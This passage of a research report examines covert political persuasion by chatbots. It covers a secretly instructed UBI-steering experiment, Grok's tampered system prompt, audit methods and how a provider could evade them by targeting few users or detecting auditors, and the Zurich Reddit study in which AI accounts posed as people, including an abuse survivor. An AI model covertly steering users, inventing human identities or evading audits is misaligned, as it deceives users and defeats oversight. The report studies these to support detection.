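The book shoppers had all asked for recommendations, which gave the chatbot a chance to steer each of them. But few people ask a chatbot what to think about government policy, so a company that wanted to shift its users' politics secretly would have to slip its arguments into conversations about other things. Velez and colleagues published the most direct test so far of how well this works in ordinary use in November 2026. They built a chatbot, got more than 3,000 people to use it for everyday tasks, and secretly instructed it to argue with some of them about universal basic income (UBI).

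### A chatbot for everyday tasks

In the summer of 2026 the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Participants were more politically engaged than other voters. They were also more Democratic: 52% were registered Democrats and 16% Republicans, compared with 39% and 31% of all registered voters in those states.

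The chatbot could search the web, hold spoken conversations and import a user's history from another company's product. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5, which 28% did at least once. For about four weeks participants used it without persuasion about UBI, earning small payments for surveys and tasks. During this period they had time to get used to the chatbot, and the researchers measured each person's opinion of UBI six times. On 5 August the researchers randomly divided the 3,160 participants still active into three groups.

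| Group | People | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | Eight weeks with a chatbot that had a hidden instruction to argue about UBI |
| Control | 1,106 | Eight weeks with the same chatbot without the instruction |
| Overt | 632 | The same as the control group, then one openly persuasive conversation about UBI in the final survey |

Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations. The final survey opened on 27 September and paid $10, and 81% of each group answered it.

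The hidden instruction in the system prompt told the chatbot to argue against the user's existing view of UBI. The researchers randomly assigned a side to argue for the few neutral users. When a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, the chatbot was to mention UBI in passing and add a sentence or two supporting its assigned side. It was to do this "at most once per conversation, briefly, and only when it fits organically".

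The researchers chose UBI because people's views on it should have been easy to change. Politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, so people can't just follow their party. It also fits into many ordinary conversations. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of participants' conversations and everyday money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

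Velez and colleagues tuned the instruction, but they did not select wording by how much it changed attitudes. With their first draft, the model raised UBI in 8 of 40 test conversations when arguing for it and 2 of 40 when arguing against it. They then used GEPA, a method in which a language model criticises and rewrites a prompt, to find wording that led the model to raise UBI often, naturally and about equally in both directions.

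### A tenth of the effect

The table gives the effects on an index of three questions about UBI. Positive numbers mean movement towards the side the chatbot argued.

| Persuasion | Effect, in SD | 95% interval | Effect on a yes/no policy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | Just below 0 to 0.069 | 1 percentage point |
| One overt conversation | 0.358 | 0.305 to 0.412 | 21 percentage points |

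The covert effect was barely large enough for the experiment to detect. The researchers had predicted its direction and used a one-sided test, in which it was statistically significant, but in a two-sided test it would fall almost exactly on the usual threshold for significance. The data are barely compatible with an effect of zero or with one twice as large as the estimate. Using the six earlier measurements made the estimate about as precise as a simple comparison of four or five times as many people.

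The percentage points are a rough guide to votes because they come from converting a five-option policy question into a yes or no, and the researchers had not specified the conversion in advance. But one point could still matter if the persuader is the company that runs the chatbot. In a state with three million voters, a third of whom use the chatbot, one more supporter per hundred users would add 10,000 votes in a referendum, or 0.33% of the total. The text-message campaign in Wisconsin gained perhaps 500 votes. A campaign has to pay to start each conversation, whereas the provider already has the users. The calculation assumes that the effect would persist in a contested campaign, which is doubtful because opponents would argue back.

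### Exposure and acceptance

A person must receive a message and then accept it to be persuaded, a distinction Chen and colleagues take from the political scientist John Zaller. Survey experiments guarantee the first step by paying people to have the conversation. Simon had argued three months earlier that getting people's attention would be harder for AI than persuading them, and exposure was indeed rare in the field experiment. The table shows approximate averages per person in the covert group over the eight weeks.

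| Conversations | Number per person |
|---|---|
| All conversations with the chatbot | 60 |
| Conversations with an opening for UBI | 18 |
| Conversations in which the chatbot mentioned UBI | 2 |
| Conversations in which it argued its assigned side | 1.2 |

Four in ten participants never encountered UBI. The topic only partly explains this, because the chatbot used only about one in ten openings to bring it up. Late in the experiment, the researchers added a daily news story and conversation starters, both chosen to create more openings. Everyone got these features, so the comparison between groups remained fair, but an ordinary chatbot might offer fewer openings.

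To find out whether scarcity explained the small effect, the researchers divided the effect on the whole group by the rise in the share of people exposed. The instruction raised the share who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so

effect on people exposed = 0.034 / 0.51, or about 0.068 SD.

The 95% interval runs from 0.000 to 0.136. The division assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who never had a persuasive conversation, which is reasonable because their chatbot otherwise behaved the same way.

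If the group had moved less only because just 51% of it received the covert message, those people would have moved by 0.36 SD, as much as people in the overt conversation. The whole group would then have moved by 0.36 × 0.51, or 0.18 SD, but the upper end of its interval was only 0.069 SD. So even people who received the covert message moved only about a fifth as much as people in the overt conversation.

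One reason may be that the chatbot mentioned UBI only in passing in the covert conversations. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named UBI totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in an overt one. People who received the covert message had nearly three such conversations on average, so they read roughly 150 words about UBI in all. That is not far short of the overt total, but it was spread over weeks in conversations about other things, and the chatbot was not supposed to press the point.

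Timing is another possible reason, because the researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, while many of the covert messages were days or weeks old. In experiments by Hackenburg's and Chen's teams, roughly 40% to 60% of a chatbot's effect on an attitude scale remained after four or five weeks. At that rate, the overt effect would fall to 0.14 to 0.21 SD, and the covert message would look a third to a half as effective rather than a fifth.

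A later analysis by Velez and colleagues fits this. Among people who'd had an opening for UBI within 24 hours of completing the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, or 0.14 after the adjustment for exposure. These people weren't a random subset, so the comparison is only suggestive. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. That survey would also have shown how quickly the overt effect faded.

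They also looked at whether more exposure produced more persuasion. They replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings for persuasion that person would provide. The third of participants with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

If every persuasive conversation had the same effect, each would add 0.034 / 1.2, or 0.028 SD. The extra 1.1 conversations would then have added only about 0.03 SD, which is smaller than the uncertainty in the comparison. So the experiment can't show whether raising UBI ten times as often would have worked better.

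### When the user is already on the subject

The researchers had run a smaller test during the settling-in period, with a less reassuring result. They gave half the enrolled participants a chatbot secretly instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health, and the other half one that gave a balanced account. They then paid participants to discuss social media with their assigned chatbot.

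The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 SD, about half the effect of the overt conversation about UBI and five times that of the covert one. Three weeks later the effect was 0.10 SD, and by the final survey it had almost disappeared. Much of the change was in beliefs about harm, such as whether scientists agree that social media is bad for mental health.

The researchers had not registered this test in advance, and it used a different topic and comparison group, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, though both instructions were secret. Covert persuasion seems to have worked much better when the conversation was already about the subject, so it matters how often users bring up politics themselves.

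People seldom talk to chatbots about elections. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, analysed 250,000 American conversations from the last full week of September 2026. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. About 0.01%, or 25 conversations, were requests for advice on whom or what to vote for. That figure is the top of the company's margin of error, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026). On the researchers' own platform, 0.74% of conversations during the eight weeks concerned the midterms.

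Older data are similar. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025 that users had agreed to release or had shared publicly. The definition of political content was broad enough to include help with an immigration form. People asked for information or drafting far more often than they expressed an opinion. None of these figures represents all chatbot users, because Claude's customers may differ from ChatGPT's and people may avoid political subjects in conversations they plan to share.

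The September figures also leave out the days closest to the election, which matter most. By Election Day, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, about ten times the share six weeks earlier, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people still wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. They were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures than in other contests.

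Voters in those contests often have no party label to follow and little prior opinion. The largest shift in the earlier election experiments was also on a ballot measure. Someone who asks a chatbot about a proposition on the way to the polls has raised the subject, may not have a view yet, and will vote before the effect can fade. The field experiment ended five weeks before the election and did not test this situation.

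### What users noticed

In the final survey, participants rated how biased the chatbot had felt and how much it had seemed to be trying to persuade them. The covert group's ratings were higher than the control group's by 0.120 SD for bias (95% interval 0.033 to 0.207) and 0.128 SD for persuasion (0.038 to 0.218). Each difference is about what would result if 12 or 13 of every 100 people had moved up one point on a five-point scale.

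The covert group was also less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, by 0.113 SD on each measure, but trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. All four differences in ratings were only just statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions asked, and the researchers treat them as exploratory.

These differences between groups don't mean that particular users worked out what was happening. Someone who ticked "somewhat agree" for bias might have been reacting to the hidden instruction or to something else, since some people in the control group ticked it too.

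Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion would hurt a company by losing it goodwill, because users who sense bias might leave. That's plausible, but the evidence is about what participants intended to do, and their actual use hadn't fallen. They had also used the chatbot for only three months. Someone with years of saved conversations on a commercial chatbot might be unhappy about bias but stay.

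The overt conversation aroused far more suspicion but still persuaded people. Participants rated it 1.55 SD more likely to be trying to persuade them, and 1.28 SD more biased, than others rated a neutral chat. Hiding the persuader's identity may also add little. In a study by Chen and colleagues, chatbots that posed as humans persuaded people no better than chatbots that admitted to being AI.

Dividing attitude change by suspicion shows whether the covert approach got more persuasion for the suspicion it caused.

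| | Covert, eight weeks | Overt, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude change (SD) | 0.034 | 0.358 |
| Rise in perceived intent to persuade (SD) | 0.128 | 1.55 |
| Rise in perceived bias (SD) | 0.120 | 1.28 |
| Attitude change per SD of perceived intent | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Attitude change per SD of perceived bias | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The covert approach caused about a tenth of the suspicion and had about a tenth of the effect, so on these figures it was no more persuasive relative to the suspicion it caused. Similarly, the subtle bookselling chatbot was mostly a weaker version of the blunt one.

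The ratios are very rough, however, because the covert attitude effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate, and the suspicion figures are uncertain too. The covert ratio could plausibly be anywhere from zero to more than double the overt one. The two groups also rated different things, since the covert group judged a chatbot it had used for months, mostly for unrelated tasks, while the overt group judged a single conversation it had just finished.

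Concealment probably helps a company mainly by keeping people in the conversation, since someone who asks for help with a budget presumably doesn't want an argument about welfare policy. The researchers generated replies under the overt instruction to messages that had led the covert chatbot to bring up UBI. A reward model trained to predict which replies users prefer scored the covert reply higher in 67% of the pairs. When the overt reply also raised UBI, the figure was 80%.

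### Reasons the effect could be larger or smaller elsewhere

Several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. Opinions on UBI were easy to shift, and the effect would likely be smaller on abortion or a presidential race. Payments encouraged people to chat, and the news stories and conversation starters steered them towards economic subjects.

Other features of the test could have reduced the effect. Participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which may have put some of them on guard. The test also relied only on an instruction, which was deliberately mild, and not on post-training. The British experiments showed that post-training can add several points to a chatbot's persuasive effect, but those gains came in conversations about politics, and nobody knows how much training would improve a two-sentence aside.

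The researchers measured opinions about one policy but didn't measure political behaviour. In the petition experiments, some strategies that hardly changed attitudes still got one person in six to sign. A chatbot that reminded only one party's supporters to vote could affect an election without changing anyone's opinion, and an experiment like this one would not detect it. A company could also make its chatbot lean left or right across hundreds of subjects instead of pushing one policy. That might have a larger total effect, but it would give outside auditors many more answers to check.

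The restrained instruction is probably the most important of these limits, because it is the easiest for a company to change. A chatbot that argued its side at all 18 openings could move attitudes by well over 0.034 SD. Multiplying the 0.028 SD per persuasive conversation by 18 gives 0.5 SD, more than the overt conversation achieved, but that is almost certainly too high, because repetition tends to bring diminishing returns and users would notice. The experiment provides little evidence of where the true effect lies between 0.034 and 0.5 SD.

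The results are reassuring about a mild hidden instruction in ordinary use. The simplest way to check how far that extends would be an experiment in which the chatbot used most of its opportunities to persuade. If attitudes moved by 0.2 SD or more while ratings of bias stayed near the control group's, the apparent trade-off between effect and suspicion would not hold. The same result from a chatbot trained on measured opinion change, under the original restrained instruction, would be even more worrying, because the chatbot would not need extra mentions of the topic that users could notice.

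Even if everything in the eight-week experiment is correct, a test on people who ask a chatbot about an obscure ballot measure in the last week before an election could overturn the reassuring reading. The effect on these people might be closer to the 0.17 SD of the social media test. A company or university could run such a test by randomly giving some of them a slanted answer and asking afterwards how they had voted, but this would interfere with a real election.

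## How hidden steering is found: Grok, audits and provider records

Early on 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began telling people about a so-called white genocide in South Africa, whatever they had asked. When a baseball podcast's account asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks against white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). It added similar remarks when asked about sinus treatments. Grok posted these replies publicly on the social network X, so users could see that other people were getting them too.

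SpaceDaily reports that when a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the subject, Grok replied that xAI had instructed it to bring the subject up. Chatbots can give false accounts of their own instructions, so the reply alone would have been weak evidence, but xAI's explanation largely agreed with it. The company said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m., directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review of prompt changes.

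Outsiders have only xAI's word for that last part. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that the company didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, and The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February. Musk had himself accused South Africa's leaders of pushing for genocide of white people, which made many people suspicious but isn't evidence that he ordered the change.

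xAI promised a monitoring team and tighter review, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change (IT-Online). This is useful, but readers can't confirm that the published text is the one Grok is running, and an employee who can get around a review can probably get around publication too.

### What a subtler change would leave behind

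Grok was easy to catch because it raised an irrelevant subject, in public, with everyone. A careful company would avoid all three. In the eight-week experiment, Velez and colleagues told their chatbot to mention universal basic income (UBI) only where it fitted, in private conversations. A second model judged whether each mention seemed natural or forced. If a forced mention was in the last paragraph of a reply, their software deleted that paragraph before the participant saw it. A filter like this would have cut the passage about farmers from the end of Grok's baseball answer.

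It would not have hidden everything because, as Velez and colleagues point out, covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot says. Their chatbot raised UBI in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, often enough for an auditor to detect.

### Audits with matched prompts

An auditor writes a fixed set of prompts and sends each one many times, because a chatbot's answers vary by chance. People or another model then score the answers, with the chatbot's identity and the date hidden. They might record whether an answer mentions a topic, which side it favours, how long it is and whether the chatbot refused. Each way of matching the prompts misses some kinds of steering.

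| Comparison | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts on different dates | A change after an update | A slant that was there from the start |
| Same prompts to different companies' chatbots | One chatbot that differs from its rivals | A slant they all share |
| Same request from opposite political sides | Better help for one side | A topic slipped into unrelated answers |

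The prompts should include many requests unrelated to politics, because questions about elections alone would not have revealed Grok's lecture.

The number of conversations an audit needs depends on how often the topic would come up anyway. Suppose an unsteered chatbot would mention UBI in 0.5% of conversations, which is an assumed figure, and the steered one mentions it in 3.4%. For a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

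*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

conversations with each version, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates and 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of success. That is 7.85 × (0.0328 + 0.0050) / 0.029², or about 350. The auditor would expect about 12 mentions from the steered chatbot and two from the other. (With counts this small, a more exact test would need nearer 400.)

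Detecting what those mentions did to people is much harder. The covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (SD). The corresponding formula for detecting a shift of *d* SD gives 2 × 7.85 / *d*² people per group, or about 13,600, if nobody has measured their attitudes beforehand. They would all have to use the chatbot for eight weeks. Velez and colleagues had earlier measurements and at least 2,300 responses to each of the seven weekly surveys they ran during the experiment, but they detected no effect in any of them.

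An auditor who already suspects a topic needs fewer than 350 conversations. The UBI chatbot took about one in nine of its opportunities to mention UBI. At that rate, if the auditor asked only about jobs and money, and an unsteered chatbot mentioned UBI in 1% of such answers, about 85 conversations per version would be enough.

An auditor who doesn't suspect a particular topic can check a thousand at once. About 50 of them would look suspicious by chance, so the auditor needs a stricter test. This only raises the number of conversations required from 350 to about 1,100, which a computer could collect in an afternoon.

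### What defeats an audit

These small numbers hold only if the company steers everyone. If it steered only one user in a hundred, such as undecided voters in a close district, the average rate of UBI mentions would rise from 0.5% to just 0.53%. An auditor using randomly chosen accounts would then need nearly a million conversations per group. Realistic test accounts would help only if the auditor guessed which details triggered the steering. A company could also learn to recognise an auditor's repetitive questions and answer them without steering, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to pollute less during emissions tests.

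The UBI chatbot shows another way personalised steering can confuse an audit. It argued against each user's own view, so an auditor who averaged the political lean of all its answers could have found little wrong. Counting how often it mentioned UBI would still have revealed the steering.

Omissions are harder to detect than additions. If a chatbot normally mentions a candidate's achievement in 0.5% of answers and then stops, an auditor needs about 1,600 conversations per version to notice, and must have thought to look for that achievement. Counting topics would also miss lukewarm descriptions, which the shopping chatbots used to steer readers away from unsponsored books.

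A difference between two sets of answers also doesn't show which set is fair. A chatbot might mention UBI more often because a government has just announced a trial of it. If rival chatbots' rate of mentioning UBI went from 0.5% to 1% over the same period, the news probably explains half a point of the increase, and the other 2.4 points need a different explanation. But this comparison treats the rivals as neutral, which many people would dispute. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recount that President Trump has called AI "woke" and that prominent Democrats have warned that models repeat biases in the human writing they learn from. An audit's evidence is therefore strongest when it shows a sudden change in one company's product, because people can find that suspicious without agreeing on what counts as neutral.

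### The companies' own tests

Some companies test their models with requests from opposite political sides. In Anthropic's test, a model would score badly if it defended one position at length and gave the opposing one a single sentence (*An update on our election safeguards*, 2026). Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, both current at the time, scored 95% and 96%. Anthropic has published its method and prompts so that others can repeat the test. OpenAI announced its own political bias evaluation in autumn 2025, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026*. In *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026), Google's vice president for trust and safety, mentions no such test. xAI had no clear elections policy in June, according to Bernard (2026) in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*.

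These tests are worth having, but they would probably have missed both Grok's lecture and the UBI chatbot, because in each case the model brought politics into answers to people who had asked about something else. Anthropic runs its test before each launch, whereas xAI's prompt changed on a product already in use. An average can also hide a problem with one topic. If the score is the share of paired requests that a model handles evenly, a model could fail every pair on one topic in twenty and still get 95%. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders check the result, but a less scrupulous company could train its model to do well on just those prompts.

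Bernard also questions the tests because Anthropic and OpenAI count refusals to discuss a political topic as a fault, and he doesn't see why a refusal is a sign of bias. He has a point if a chatbot refuses to discuss all candidates, since it then treats them alike. But a chatbot that discussed one party's scandals and refused to discuss the other's would be badly biased, so auditors need to record refusals separately for each side.

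Most of the companies' other election safeguards address how customers use the models. Anthropic tested Claude on 300 harmful election requests, such as attempts to produce misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Sonnet 4.6 to all but about one. In longer simulated conversations, where someone tried to build an influence operation step by step, the two models responded appropriately 94% and 90% of the time. Anthropic also tested whether models could run such an operation on their own. The latest models refused nearly every task with their safeguards in place, but Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview completed more than half without them.

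OpenAI bans political advertisements from ChatGPT and prohibits customers from using its products for mass campaign messages. It also says it designs ChatGPT not to nudge people by concealing relevant facts or viewpoints. Because that commitment concerns OpenAI's own conduct, even good results on customers' misuse can't show whether the company is keeping it.

### What providers find in their records

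Unlike an outside auditor, a chatbot company can see what its customers ask the chatbot to do. OpenAI used its records of these requests to expose two covert campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026).

The Russian operators ran the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its supposed leader, Mia Clark, did not exist. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the centre recruited real people in Latin America, who produced much of what it published and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region.

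The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May, they released a recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

The operators also used ChatGPT for office work, including reports to their bosses. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that this revealed details of campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. The reports discussed wages, hiring and firing, so OpenAI concluded that the operators probably controlled the centre rather than just working for it. Checking the centre's articles for AI-written text would have revealed much less, because people had written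 most of them.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Roughly a dozen online outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles, write the pitches to editors and produce batches of social media comments. The comments attracted few likes or replies.

OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns on a scale from 1 to 6, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. OpenAI bases the ratings on how far the material spread, using fact-checks and official denials as evidence. The ratings don't measure whether anyone changed their mind, since people can see a false story and its denial without believing either.

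### The campaigns nobody found

The number of campaigns a company finds depends on how many there are and how good it is at finding them. Two discoveries would suggest four campaigns if OpenAI catches half of those that use ChatGPT, but a hundred if it catches one in fifty. We can't tell from the report which rate is closer to the truth. The first known Iranian article appeared in July 2025, 15 months before the report, and the last appeared in the same month as the report, so even a campaign that is eventually found can run for over a year first.

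The campaigns a company catches probably aren't typical either. OpenAI found another fake Russian think tank, which it exposed in August 2026, through an investigation of AI-generated social media posts. A group that posted less would have left fewer leads. Operators also increasingly use several companies' models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), so each company may see only part of the work. Those who run an open model on their own computers leave no provider records.

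Comparing the campaigns two companies discover could give a rough estimate of how many exist, by a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one company finds 20 campaigns, another finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second company found a quarter of the campaigns on the first company's list, so its 15 may be a quarter of all campaigns, which would make the total 60. Both companies would miss the best-hidden campaigns, so 60 would probably be too low.

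The US government used to do more of this work. The Trump administration has closed an FBI task force on foreign influence and the State Department's Global Engagement Center, and has scaled back the intelligence agencies' Foreign Malign Influence Center, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026). The Brennan Center, which opposes the cuts, wants AI companies to do more detection and reporting themselves. That may help with foreign operatives, but a company that was steering its own users would be unlikely to report itself.

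Outsiders would need access to real conversations to check for that, and users have good reasons to keep those private. In a pilot project, Anthropic let three research groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluator METR, analyse roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers wrote questions, and Claude answered them for each conversation. The researchers saw only totals and descriptions of groups of similar answers, not the conversations themselves. To protect privacy, Anthropic drops any group with too few conversations or accounts, which could also hide steering aimed at a few dozen users. The researchers also depend on the company's own model to read the conversations accurately, so this method is better for studying how people use Claude than for catching a dishonest provider.

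### Warning the users

People might resist hidden steering without detecting it if they were generally more careful with chatbots. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans to test a short warning that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Participants then talked about housing policy with GPT-4.1, or about one of 15 other political questions with Grok 4.5. The chatbots had instructions to change participants' minds.

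The warning reduced the change in opinion by 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%). But without a warning, opinions moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and the warning reduced that by 2.1 points, or a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics differently and the 8.4-point average is very imprecise, so the true proportion is uncertain, but 48% may be too high.

Telling some participants which side the chatbot would argue gave them no detectable extra protection. That is encouraging, because users facing hidden steering wouldn't know the side. Trust in AI generally did not fall detectably. However, participants read the warning just before a single conversation, and a permanent notice at the bottom of the screen might do much less, as the "Sponsored" labels did for book shoppers.

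A short lesson may also help. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training, and AI then had lower odds of persuading them. They rated their own knowledge of AI more highly after the lesson, but people who gave higher ratings were no harder to persuade, so it isn't clear why the lesson helped.

DiGiuseppe and Robison gave a more partisan warning, that ChatGPT leaned towards the opposing party. For one group they added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. The warning cut persuasion by 23% without the picture and by 28% with it. People who saw the picture stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing back.

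However, the chatbot they were arguing with was trying to correct them. Each participant started with a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and DiGiuseppe and Robison instructed ChatGPT to change it while remaining truthful. In the control group, 34% gave up the belief entirely, compared with 22% of those who saw the stronger warning. A politician who tells supporters that a chatbot is biased may therefore make them resist its corrections as well as its propaganda. Orchinik and Rand's milder warning could have the same drawback, but they tested it only on contested political questions, where a chatbot can change someone's mind without correcting an error.

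## The Reddit experiment and the line between persuasion and manipulation

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite strangers to argue them out of it. They publicly award a "delta" to replies that make them reconsider. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to join these arguments. The users had asked for persuasion, so the dispute that followed was about the researchers' methods.

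*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's own summary, describes a system that randomly assigned each suitable post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies drew only on the post. Personalised replies also used a language model's guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their last 100 posts and comments. The remaining replies came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas. For each post the system wrote 16 drafts, another model picked one through a knockout tournament, and an account posted it after a delay of about 15 minutes. This process resembles the reward-model selection in the British experiments, except that an ordinary language model made the choice.

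Although none of the users had given informed consent, the researchers told the model that they had, and that it therefore need not worry about ethics or privacy when guessing their traits, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

### Invented people

The accounts' invented identities included a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces one comment that describes being abused at 15 by a 22-year-old woman. The researchers said they had read every comment to make sure it was harmless, which means a team member approved this one.

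Reddit later let the forum's moderators release an archive of the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them, from more than 30 accounts.

| What the comment contained | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagreement or correction | 93.3% |
| Appeal to outside sources, such as laws or studies | 74.8% |
| Concession or partial agreement | 72.6% |
| Appeal to personal experience | 64.7% |
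| Reference to the other person's identity | 46.1% |
| An identity claimed by the account | 42.9% |
| Appeal to formal credentials | 3.9% |

A typical comment conceded something, disagreed with the rest, and supported its argument with a source or a personal story. The stories are the most troubling, because a language model has no personal experiences to recount. But the 42.9% figure for identity claims doesn't measure how often the accounts posed as victims, because a claim could be about a job or nationality as well as about surviving abuse.

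A language model labelled the comments, and the researchers checked only samples of its labels. They report that human commenters on the forum appeal to authority much less often, but that comparison comes from earlier studies of other discussions. In their summary, they describe confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, as especially common in the comments. However, it ranks fifth of eight biases in their own figures, at 24.4%. The labels describe only the text, so they can't show that any reader reasoned badly.

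### How it came out

According to the Zurich team, no user suggested that AI had written the comments. Reddit said it had not known either. The experiment became public because the researchers told the moderators about it on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that the setting was ethical because people there ask for arguments against their views. The moderators replied that they had helped many researchers who asked first, and that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum without experimenting on anyone (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

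The moderators complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, but that the risks were minimal and the findings too important to suppress. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, then called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. After that, the university said the researchers had decided not to publish.

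Before the experiment, the university's ethics committee called the study "exceptionally challenging". Its non-binding advice was that the team should justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The committee has since promised stricter reviews and said it will consult online communities before such experiments. The team had also changed its plans. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* says the committee had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers never sought approval for replies based on guesses about each user.

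Samia Hurst, a Swiss bioethicist, told Horizons in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people who take part in a study are providing a service, so researchers must tell them about the risks even when these are low. Users who posted on r/changemyview had agreed to let strangers challenge their views, but not to let anyone profile them or pose as an abuse survivor to persuade them.

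### Why the deltas prove little

The AI replies appear to have been far more persuasive than human comments. Personalised replies won a delta 18.0% of the time, generic replies 16.8%, and replies from the model trained on past winning comments 9.0%, compared with 2.7% for human comments.

However, the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI repliers. The human figure includes everyone who commented directly on a post, even people who quickly wrote a sentence, while the AI posted the best of 16 drafts, typically about 226 words long. The team also ranked its personalised replies above 98% of the forum's most experienced persuaders, but those people had chosen which posts to answer, and their record came from the previous year.

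Missing posts are another problem. The team had commented on 1,061 posts but counted only 478, leaving out those that had since disappeared from the forum. An author who tires of an argument and deletes the post is unlikely to have awarded a delta. If none of the missing posts produced one, and they were spread evenly, the success rate of personalised replies would be

18.0% × 478 / 1,061 = 8.1%.

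That is still three times the human rate, so deletions alone can't explain the gap, but they could account for more than half of the AI's apparent success.

A delta is also a weak measure of attitude. The researchers didn't ask posters for their opinions before and after reading the replies, or a month later. A poster might award a delta for one good point and keep the same overall view, or feel obliged to give one to somebody who has just described being abused. The experiment didn't vary whether a reply used an invented identity, so it can't show how much the lies contributed.

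The comparison between the three kinds of reply is sounder, because the researchers assigned them at random. There is no sign in it that profiling helped. With roughly 160 posts in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points, and the personalised replies beat the generic ones by 1.2 points. Replies from the model trained on past winning replies did worse than the generic ones, though they also differed in other ways. The British researchers had likewise gained almost nothing by training models to copy successful conversations.

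### Three accounts of manipulation

Few people would defend the invented abuse survivor. It is harder to say what was wrong with it in a way that also settles less extreme cases, and philosophers have proposed several answers. (Legislators have adopted definitions of their own.)

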